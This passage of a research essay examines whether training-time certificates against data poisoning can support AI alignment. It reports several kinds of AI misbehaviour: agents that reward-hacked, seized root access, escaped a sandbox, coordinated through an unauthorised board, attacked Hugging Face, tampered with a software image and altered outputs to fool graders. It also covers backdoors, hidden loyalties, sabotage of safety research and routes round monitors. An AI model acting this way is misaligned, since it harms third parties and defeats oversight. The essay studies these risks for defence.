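The experiments fine-tuned ResNet-18, an image classifier pretrained on a large photo collection, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The main runs made eight passes through the data with σ = 3 and batches of 128 images. The paper treats each run as approximately a single Gaussian mechanism. Under this approximation, an answer that 99% of CIFAR-10 runs give is safe against adding or removing just under 50 images in a training set of 50,000. More passes weaken this guarantee. For comparison, a unanimous vote among 100 shards is safe against 49 such changes.

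For backdoors, the certificate also covers an attacker who alters the test image by a limited distance, so it shows that a small trigger can't change the answer, even combined with poisoned training data. For a large trigger, an auditor can only certify the answer to each image as it arrives, as with voting.

The paper also corrects an earlier certificate by Liu, Cullen and colleagues, which assumed that changing several examples could move the summed gradient no further than changing one. A mistake in the privacy accounting can therefore invalidate a certificate based on it, even if the training code is correct.

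To estimate p₁, the developer has to train many models. If 300 runs all give the same answer, the developer can be 95% confident that p₁ is at least 99%. Training that many models is practical for a small classifier or a language-model adapter. Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 adapters in under two hours. For a frontier model, it would mean repeating the most expensive part of development 300 times. If the developer then answers each query by a vote of all 300 models, each answer also takes 300 times as much compute.

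### What the probability refers to

A limit of 0.75% means that if an attacker chose the poisoned data and the developer then trained on it many times, with fresh randomness each time, at most 0.75% of the models would show the bad outcome. But a developer normally trains a large model only once, and the limit can't be used to show that this particular model is free of the bad outcome. The limit is a usable risk estimate for someone deciding whether to start a training run, but it is less useful to an auditor who has to approve a particular finished model.

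The proof also assumes that the attacker cannot predict the noise or the choice of batches. The deterministic certificates in earlier sections hold even if the attacker knows the random seed, but this proof does not. The developer could keep the seed secret until training ends and then give it to an auditor, who could rerun selected steps.

Repeated training runs weaken the guarantee. A developer who trains ten models and keeps the one with the best test scores might also be selecting for the poisoned behaviour. In the worst case, the chance of a bad outcome is ten times as high as with a single run.

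The largest gap is that private training doesn't prove the clean probability p is one in a million, as the calculations above assumed. If the outcome never appears in n clean runs, the developer can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n, so showing that p is below one in a million would take about three million runs. Smaller models are cheaper to train repeatedly, but their results may not carry over to larger ones.

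Choosing what to test is also difficult. If the developer knows the trigger, they can try it on the finished model, and the certificate adds little. If they don't, they can't measure how often clean training would produce a model that responds to it. Defining the bad outcome more broadly, as the existence of any prompt that makes the model misbehave, would make the bound useless, because clean models usually have such prompts too and p would be close to 1.

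A narrower outcome may work better, such as an agent running one particular command when it sees some string of random characters. The developer could test millions of random strings on a model trained only on trusted data. If none triggers the command, that suggests p is small for a typical string, although an attacker may choose an untypical one. The guarantee would then combine a proof of how far tampering can raise the probability with an empirical judgement of what the probability is without tampering.

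### Combining statistical and computed bounds

A developer could use differential privacy for the long early stage of training, where computed bounds fail, and computed bounds for a short late stage. For example, it might pretrain a model with differential privacy and then fine-tune only the last layer. The pretrained model counts as fragile if the auditor's bounds can't rule out that permitted tampering with the fine-tuning data leads to a particular harmful answer. Fragility depends only on the pretrained model, so the privacy guarantee limits how much poisoned pretraining data can raise the probability of fragility. If one in a million models pretrained on clean data is fragile, then with VaultGemma's privacy settings and 30 planted sequences, at most 0.75% of models pretrained on the poisoned data are. If the model isn't fragile, no permitted tampering with the fine-tuning data can produce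 the harmful answer.

This would give a single guarantee for both stages, but it would have the weaknesses of each. Loose bounds would make many harmless models count as fragile, which raises p, and private pretraining would reduce the model's quality. Nobody appears to have tried the combination on a language model.

A developer can also add noise once, after training, instead of at every step, but this requires a proven limit on how far an attacker can move the weights. In the earlier last-layer example, replacing 100 of 100,000 training examples moved the weights by at most 0.2. If the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight, the attacker's shift is at most two standard deviations. Any outcome that had a one-in-a-million chance without the attack then has less than a 0.3% chance with it. The noise typically changes a score by about 0.1, which matters only for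 close decisions.

Bounds on a model's parameters can also reduce the noise needed when a developer protects privacy by adding noise to the model's answers instead of its training. The usual method adds enough noise to each answer to hide a change to one example in the worst possible dataset. Sosnin and colleagues instead use the bounds to show how stable an answer is for the actual dataset. If changing any k examples cannot alter a yes-or-no answer, the noise can shrink to e^(−βk) times its usual level, where β depends on the privacy target. With β = 0.1 and k = 50, less than 1% of the noise remains.

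The saving is largest for answers that the parameter bounds already certify against poisoning, so it helps privacy more than security. There is no saving when the bounds are too wide to certify anything, as they would be for pretraining a large language model.

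## What a guarantee against data tampering is worth for alignment

If someone overcame these obstacles and produced a training-time certificate for a frontier model, it would be evidence about alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers intend. But the certificate would rule out only one of the ways alignment can fail.

### A guarantee relative to the clean run

Sosnin and colleagues define what a certificate has to prove in a general form:

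for every dataset D′ in T(D), the trained model M(D′) has property P.

For a certificate of stability, P is "gives the same answer to this prompt as the clean model", whether or not that answer is good. If the clean model lies in response to the prompt, the certificate proves that a model trained on tampered data would tell the same lie, whatever the attacker did within the budget.

P can also be a desirable property, such as answering the prompt honestly. But T(D) includes the original dataset D, because an attacker may choose to change nothing. If the model trained on D is dishonest, then the claim that every model trained on a dataset in T(D) has P is false, and no sound method can prove it. Verifying the training process can therefore protect the alignment that clean training produces, but it can't make the model more aligned than that.

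For a known prompt, the auditor can also run the finished model and reject an obviously bad answer without a certificate. A certificate helps more when the answer is hard to judge, such as a long program that may contain a hidden flaw. The certificate shows that tampering within the budget did not cause the answer, so the auditor can trust the answer as much as the clean training procedure. The auditor has to assess that procedure by other means.

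Suppose a model trained on clean data misbehaves on 10 in every 10,000 requests, and tampering could add one more. Certifying that tampering changed none of the answers would then reduce the rate only from 11 to 10 in 10,000. Counting requests understates the benefit, though, because an attacker can choose the request on which misbehaviour does the most damage.

### Tampering that a certificate could cover

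People who plant documents on the web closely resemble the unbounded attacker. They can install a backdoor during ordinary pretraining with 250 documents, so a certificate that holds against a few hundred would cover a realistic threat.

Contractors who rate a model's answers can tamper with preference data by reversing their judgements. Suppose 200 contractors each supply 500 comparisons. To protect against two dishonest contractors, a certificate that counts comparisons must cover k = 1,000 changes, but the published certificates for preference tuning cover at most 9. Voting can protect against them more easily if the developer keeps each contractor's comparisons in a single shard. Two dishonest contractors then control at most two voters, so a lead of five votes is enough.

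Insiders could try to give a model a hidden loyalty to a person or organisation. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built such models by fine-tuning Qwen-2.5 at three sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models encouraged users to act on their extreme views when doing so would benefit one particular politician, and otherwise behaved normally. The training set had about 60,000 synthetic conversations, including many similar ones in which the model refused.

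The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to activate it, in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. Lamerton and Roger then tried five auditing techniques that use only the model's outputs. None of them found the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician it favoured, and even then the best detection rate was 17%.

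A certificate would be valuable here because testing works so badly, but it would have to hold against a large number of poisoned samples. In the runs where Lamerton and Roger diluted the poison with ordinary conversations, the models were trained on about 48,000 poisoned samples, counting repeats. A simple backdoor with a fixed trigger needed fewer than 1,000. A future certificate might protect against an insider who plants a simple trigger through a small number of records, but it would probably not protect against a loyalty as complex as this one, unless someone finds a way to instil it with much less data.

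Nor would it cover an insider who can change the training code, the random seed or the data filters as well as the data.

### Who could justify a value of k

The proof takes k as given, and someone has to argue that no attacker could have changed more records than that.

A certificate that covers a fixed number of poisoned documents is hard to apply to web text. At the rates estimated for poisoned web comments, an automated campaign that reached a million pages would plant about 1,300 documents. The limit also applies to all attackers combined, so a certificate for 250 documents doesn't cover two groups that plant 200 each. And it's unclear what would count as the clean dataset, since the web is full of spam and propaganda that people wrote for reasons other than tampering with training data.

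A developer can estimate tampering by contractors more easily, because it knows how many it employs and which records each one touched, and it can check some of their work. The claim that no more than two of 200 are colluding is open to dispute, but it concerns identifiable people. For insiders, the developer has to base its estimate on access logs and limits on how many records one person can change without a second person's approval.

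Better records of where data came from make k easier to justify, but they can also make the certificate less necessary. If a developer knows that only 500 documents come from doubtful sources, it can drop those documents. A certificate is most useful when many people each supply a little data and any of them might be dishonest, but probably few are. Preference ratings and user feedback fit this description better than web text does.

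### Proving which code and data the developer used

A certificate describes the result of running a declared program on declared data. An outside auditor with only the finished weights can't tell whether they came from that run. The developer might have added secret data or trained the model differently.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model's weights. In one of the paper's methods, the developer commits to a random seed in advance, so it can't later pick one that supports a false account of the training. Another method uses the fact that models temporarily overfit to examples they have just seen, which lets a verifier test whether training included a given example. The paper's procedures caught all the attacks known from earlier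 work. The overfitting test would probably work less well on a model trained with differential privacy, which is designed to hide the influence of individual examples.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes an older approach, proof of learning, in which the developer hands over a series of saved checkpoints, with the state of the optimiser and a record of the data used between each pair. The verifier repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and rejects the proof if the result differs too much from the developer's. Checking every segment means repeating the whole run.

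Checking a random sample of training steps takes less compute than checking them all, but it can miss small changes. Suppose a developer secretly trains on 250 extra documents, each in a different step, and the verifier repeats 1% of the steps exactly. The verifier has a 92% chance of repeating at least one altered step. If all 250 documents are in a single step, the chance is only 1%. Small differences between processors make tampering harder to detect, because the verifier has to tolerate them and a developer can hide changes of the same size.

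Cryptography can let an auditor check training without seeing the data or the weights. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer commits to both and then proves that running the declared algorithm on this data gives these weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit in which auditors can then request the result of any function of the committed data or model, along with a proof that the result is correct. For example, an auditor could count the documents that came from a suspicious website.

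These proofs are still far too slow for language models. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that most early work covered simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a more recent system, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of the image classifier VGG-11. At that speed, proving the 3.5 million training steps of LLM-jp-4 would take about a century, and each of those steps involves far more computation than a VGG-11 step. Developers may also object that the proof encodes the training procedure, which they often treat as a trade secret.

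Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving a finished model's test scores instead. In their protocol, the developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses test sequences, and the developer proves how well the committed model scores on them. Because the auditor chooses last, the developer can't adjust the model to the test. Generating a proof for the operations they benchmarked took 41 to 59 seconds for models of just over a billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, which is fast enough to be practical. The proof makes the results of a behavioural test trustworthy, but it can't replace a proof of training because it doesn't show which data the developer used.

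For now, the realistic option is to give a trusted auditor full access and let them repeat part of the run. To check the certificate, the auditor would also need to recalculate the bounds.

### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the program that scored their test. The investigation did not cover how this behaviour arose in training.

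OpenAI looked at that question in its technical report on the incident. Its explanation centres on reward hacking, which means finding an unintended way to score well on a task. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It managed to write files into the environment that held the original, copied the answer and was rewarded, so training reinforced the behaviour. In another task, an agent needed to change the time on a social media post but had no tool to do it. It gave itself full control of the machine and was rewarded for that too.

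OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. It also cites persistence, learned communication between agents and impossible tasks as factors. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI doesn't attribute the incident to poisoned training data and, as far as anyone has shown, training without tampering produced this behavior. A perfect certificate would have confirmed that tampering wasn't the cause, but the agents would have been just as willing to attack.

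Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four related cases in which Claude models entered real systems without authorisation. These cases had no outside attacker either. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

A certificate assumes that tampering is limited to k records and never reaches the training code. The OpenAI incident also suggests that a model may break both assumptions, without help from a human attacker, if it can write to the systems used to train it or its successors. During training, agents left notes on shared systems, and other agents found them and sometimes used the same systems to collaborate. The model that drove the attack had trained while the unauthorised message board was available. Agents later obtained credentials for parts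 of OpenAI's research infrastructure and replaced a trusted software image in a cache, although OpenAI found no evidence that anything else ran the replacement.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one kind of harmful behaviour can also make it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user that it was insecure. On questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, did not change in this way.

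Whether a certificate covers this depends on where the data came from. If an attacker planted the insecure code and the number of examples is within the certificate's budget, a certificate for the unrelated questions would rule the effect out. If the developer collected the same code by accident, or chose it for a reason that seemed sensible, the code counts as part of the clean dataset, and the certificate does not rule the effect out, even though the model would be just as misaligned.

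Insecure code isn't the only cause of emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also found it after reinforcement learning. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Owain Evans, who helped discover the effect, describes a model that Anthropic trained in a setting where it learned to reward hack by cheating on coding tasks. The model became more broadly misaligned, and when Anthropic had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

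*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) offers a reason why the behaviour spreads. A model can learn to misbehave on the training task alone, but general misbehaviour fits the training data better and is more robust to perturbations. Stability does not make a model's answers more likely to be good, and if that robustness extends to changes in the data, general misalignment might even be easier to certify as stable than narrow misalignment.

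Other tools may suit this problem better. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the original model's internal representations to measure how similar test prompts were to the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was to the centre of that data, the more the fine-tuned model misbehaved on it. The rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before training begins, a developer could use this distance to decide which prompts to test. Li and colleagues found no single internal direction for misalignment that carries over between models, so a detector built for one model may not work on another.

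### Data written by models

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. This can pass on traits that nobody can see in the text, an effect known as subliminal learning. For example, training a model on Clarke and colleagues' number lists could make it answer in German, even though the lists contained no German.

A certificate with a small budget is little help here, because the model that wrote the data may have influenced every record. If all n records might be affected, the auditor has to set the budget k to n. The permitted datasets then include every possible dataset of that size, and no useful property holds for all of them. A voting ensemble also fails, because every shard contains affected data.

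Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this threat in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* by having a Claude model write training data that passed a safety monitor but made a small research model misaligned.

Certificates could still help if the auditor first applied them to the model that writes the training data. Suppose a teacher model writes 100,000 records for a student, and the auditor certifies that tampering with the teacher's training data could not have changed 99,000 of them. At most 1,000 of the student's records can then differ from the clean version, so a certificate for the student that tolerates 1,000 changed records (k = 1,000) would cover tampering at both stages. Without the first certificate, a single poisoned record in the teacher's data might affect all 100,000 records.

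The auditor would have to certify entire records, because changing even one word produces a different record. That is far beyond current methods, since Ghitu and Wicker could certify only the first few words of a preference-tuned model's answers as unchanged. This method also would not detect a trait that the teacher acquired from clean training.

### The case for spending money on certificates

The strongest practical argument for certificates is that backdoors are hard to find in other ways. NDTV quotes Anthropic as expecting backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", and the results on hidden loyalties support this.

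Developers already have to make claims about this risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. One of its main claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. It gives less than a page to the argument for this claim, and about nine pages to the claim that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, finds the argument about engineered misalignment unsatisfying. A certificate would be direct evidence for part of that claim, though it would not cover changes to code or tampering beyond the budget.

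Certificates could also help to explain incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to look for root causes, including whether misbehaviour goes back to particular reinforcement learning runs. If an auditor had stored an enclosure of the parameters that tampering could have produced, investigators could check it against the prompt that led to the incident. If every model in the enclosure gives the same harmful answer, poisoning within the budget was not the cause, and investigators can concentrate on the rewards and the training tasks.

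Sosnin and colleagues' method can also cover the removal of data, which would help when suspicious records are found after training. If a certificate covers the removal of any 100 records, investigators can show, without retraining the model, that deleting a particular 100 would not have changed its answer.

These uses work only when certification succeeds, because a failed check may mean only that the bound is loose. For a frontier model, nearly every check would currently fail. Tracing methods, such as the one that *Follow the Gradient* tests, compare the gradients of training examples with those of harmful outputs. They can suggest which records to look at first, but can't prove that the other records were harmless.

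### The case for spending it elsewhere

Developers might prevent more harm by spending the same money on checking where data comes from, filtering it and testing the finished model. Filtering takes little computation compared with training. By a common rule of thumb, reading a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on one takes about six. A monitor with one billion parameters could therefore process the entire training set of a 100-billion-parameter model with about 0.3% of the computation needed to train it. Interval bounds can multiply the computation needed for training by two or more, and so far they have provided no useful guarantees at that scale.

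Monitoring can also catch attacks that are too large for any foreseeable certificate to cover. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 randomly chosen conversations from each training set were. It could identify poisoned conversations even when they were a small share of the data, though less precisely as that share shrank. At the lowest share they tested, 3.125%, a random sample of 100 has a 96% chance of containing at least one poisoned conversation. By contrast, finding 250 planted documents among a billion would require screening almost the whole billion.

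A filter can only remove poisoned data that it detects. Lamerton and Roger cite research on backdoors that arise from training examples that are individually harmless. Even a good filter may miss these if it reads one record at a time, while a certificate would cover them without anyone having to identify them. This is a good reason to keep researching certificates, but a weaker reason to use them in production today, because for a large model they can't cover enough training records to stop known attacks.

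Voting is the main exception, at least for fine-tuning on data from many outside contributors. It already works on models with a few billion parameters, and a developer can estimate how many contributors might be dishonest. The developer still has to weigh the cost of running many models against the cost of checking contributors more carefully.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Training-time certificates are a small part of a larger dispute about whether mathematical guarantees can make AI safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out the ambitious version. A guaranteed safe system would come with three things:

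- a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee could be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of violating the specification. The world model can be incomplete, but it should cover all the future effects that matter for the specification and be conservative where possible.

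In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that the real world is too messy for such proofs. Physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of symbolic rules, and even if they had them, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Dickson argues that engineers have known about these practical limits for decades and that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly ignored them. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a similar point about biology, where proving that an AI system's actions are harmless would require vastly more knowledge than anyone has. The speaker welcomes using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

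Supporters reply that the past record of formal methods is a poor guide because AI systems will become much better at mathematics. AI has since made very rapid progress in mathematics, which helps with the verifier, but a better prover can't provide missing facts about biology or a definition of what counts as acceptable.

A training-time certificate avoids much of Dickson's objection because it covers only a computer program and a list of permitted changes to a dataset, both of which can be described exactly. The remaining difficulty is mostly computation, which better mathematics and faster computers can help with. But the choice of k still depends on a claim about people, and no proof about the training program can establish that nobody tampered with more than 250 documents.

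Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence under their strict definitions. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, a trusted system as one that people assume to be safe, and artificial general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human ability. The result doesn't rule out a certificate that one answer would have been the same after clean training, which is a much weaker claim. It does suggest that anyone who wants a guarantee of safety in general will have to accept less demanding definitions.

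### Whether a certificate could prove alignment itself

A certificate of correctness would prove more than a certificate of stability, but it needs a right answer to compare the model's output with, such as the label on a handwritten digit. For alignment, someone would have to define P, the property that makes a model's behaviour acceptable, precisely enough for a computer to check.

An auditor can establish correctness on a fixed list of prompts by combining an ordinary test with a stability certificate. The auditor reads the finished model's answer to each prompt and decides whether it is acceptable. If the answer is also certified stable, the model would have given the same answer after clean training or any tampering the certificate covers. But a model can behave well on every listed prompt and badly on others, as the models with hidden loyalties did.

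For agents, the specification could be a rule about actions, such as "connect only to the approved package server". A computer can easily check such a rule, and a proof that an agent follows it on all inputs would be much stronger than a list of tests. But OpenAI's agents could have obeyed this rule and still reached the internet, because they exploited the approved package server, which then made the outside connections for them. A better rule would have to forbid using a permitted service for a purpose the developer hadn't authorised, and nobody knows how to express that mathematically for every service an agent might use.

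Another option is to have a second model score the behaviour and to certify that the score stays above some level. Liang and colleagues' protocol can already prove some automatic scores for a finished model, such as its loss on a set of example refusals. But the certificate would cover only the score, so a model that had learned to fool the judge would pass. OpenAI reports that its agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs so that automated graders wouldn't notice their cheating. The judge might also be poisoned, so it would need its own certificate.

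People can often recognise misaligned behaviour without a formal definition, but doing so can take a lot of work. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 on AI usage over six days to study roughly 1,300 transcripts from one incident. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and didn't notice some of the agents' mistakes for some time.
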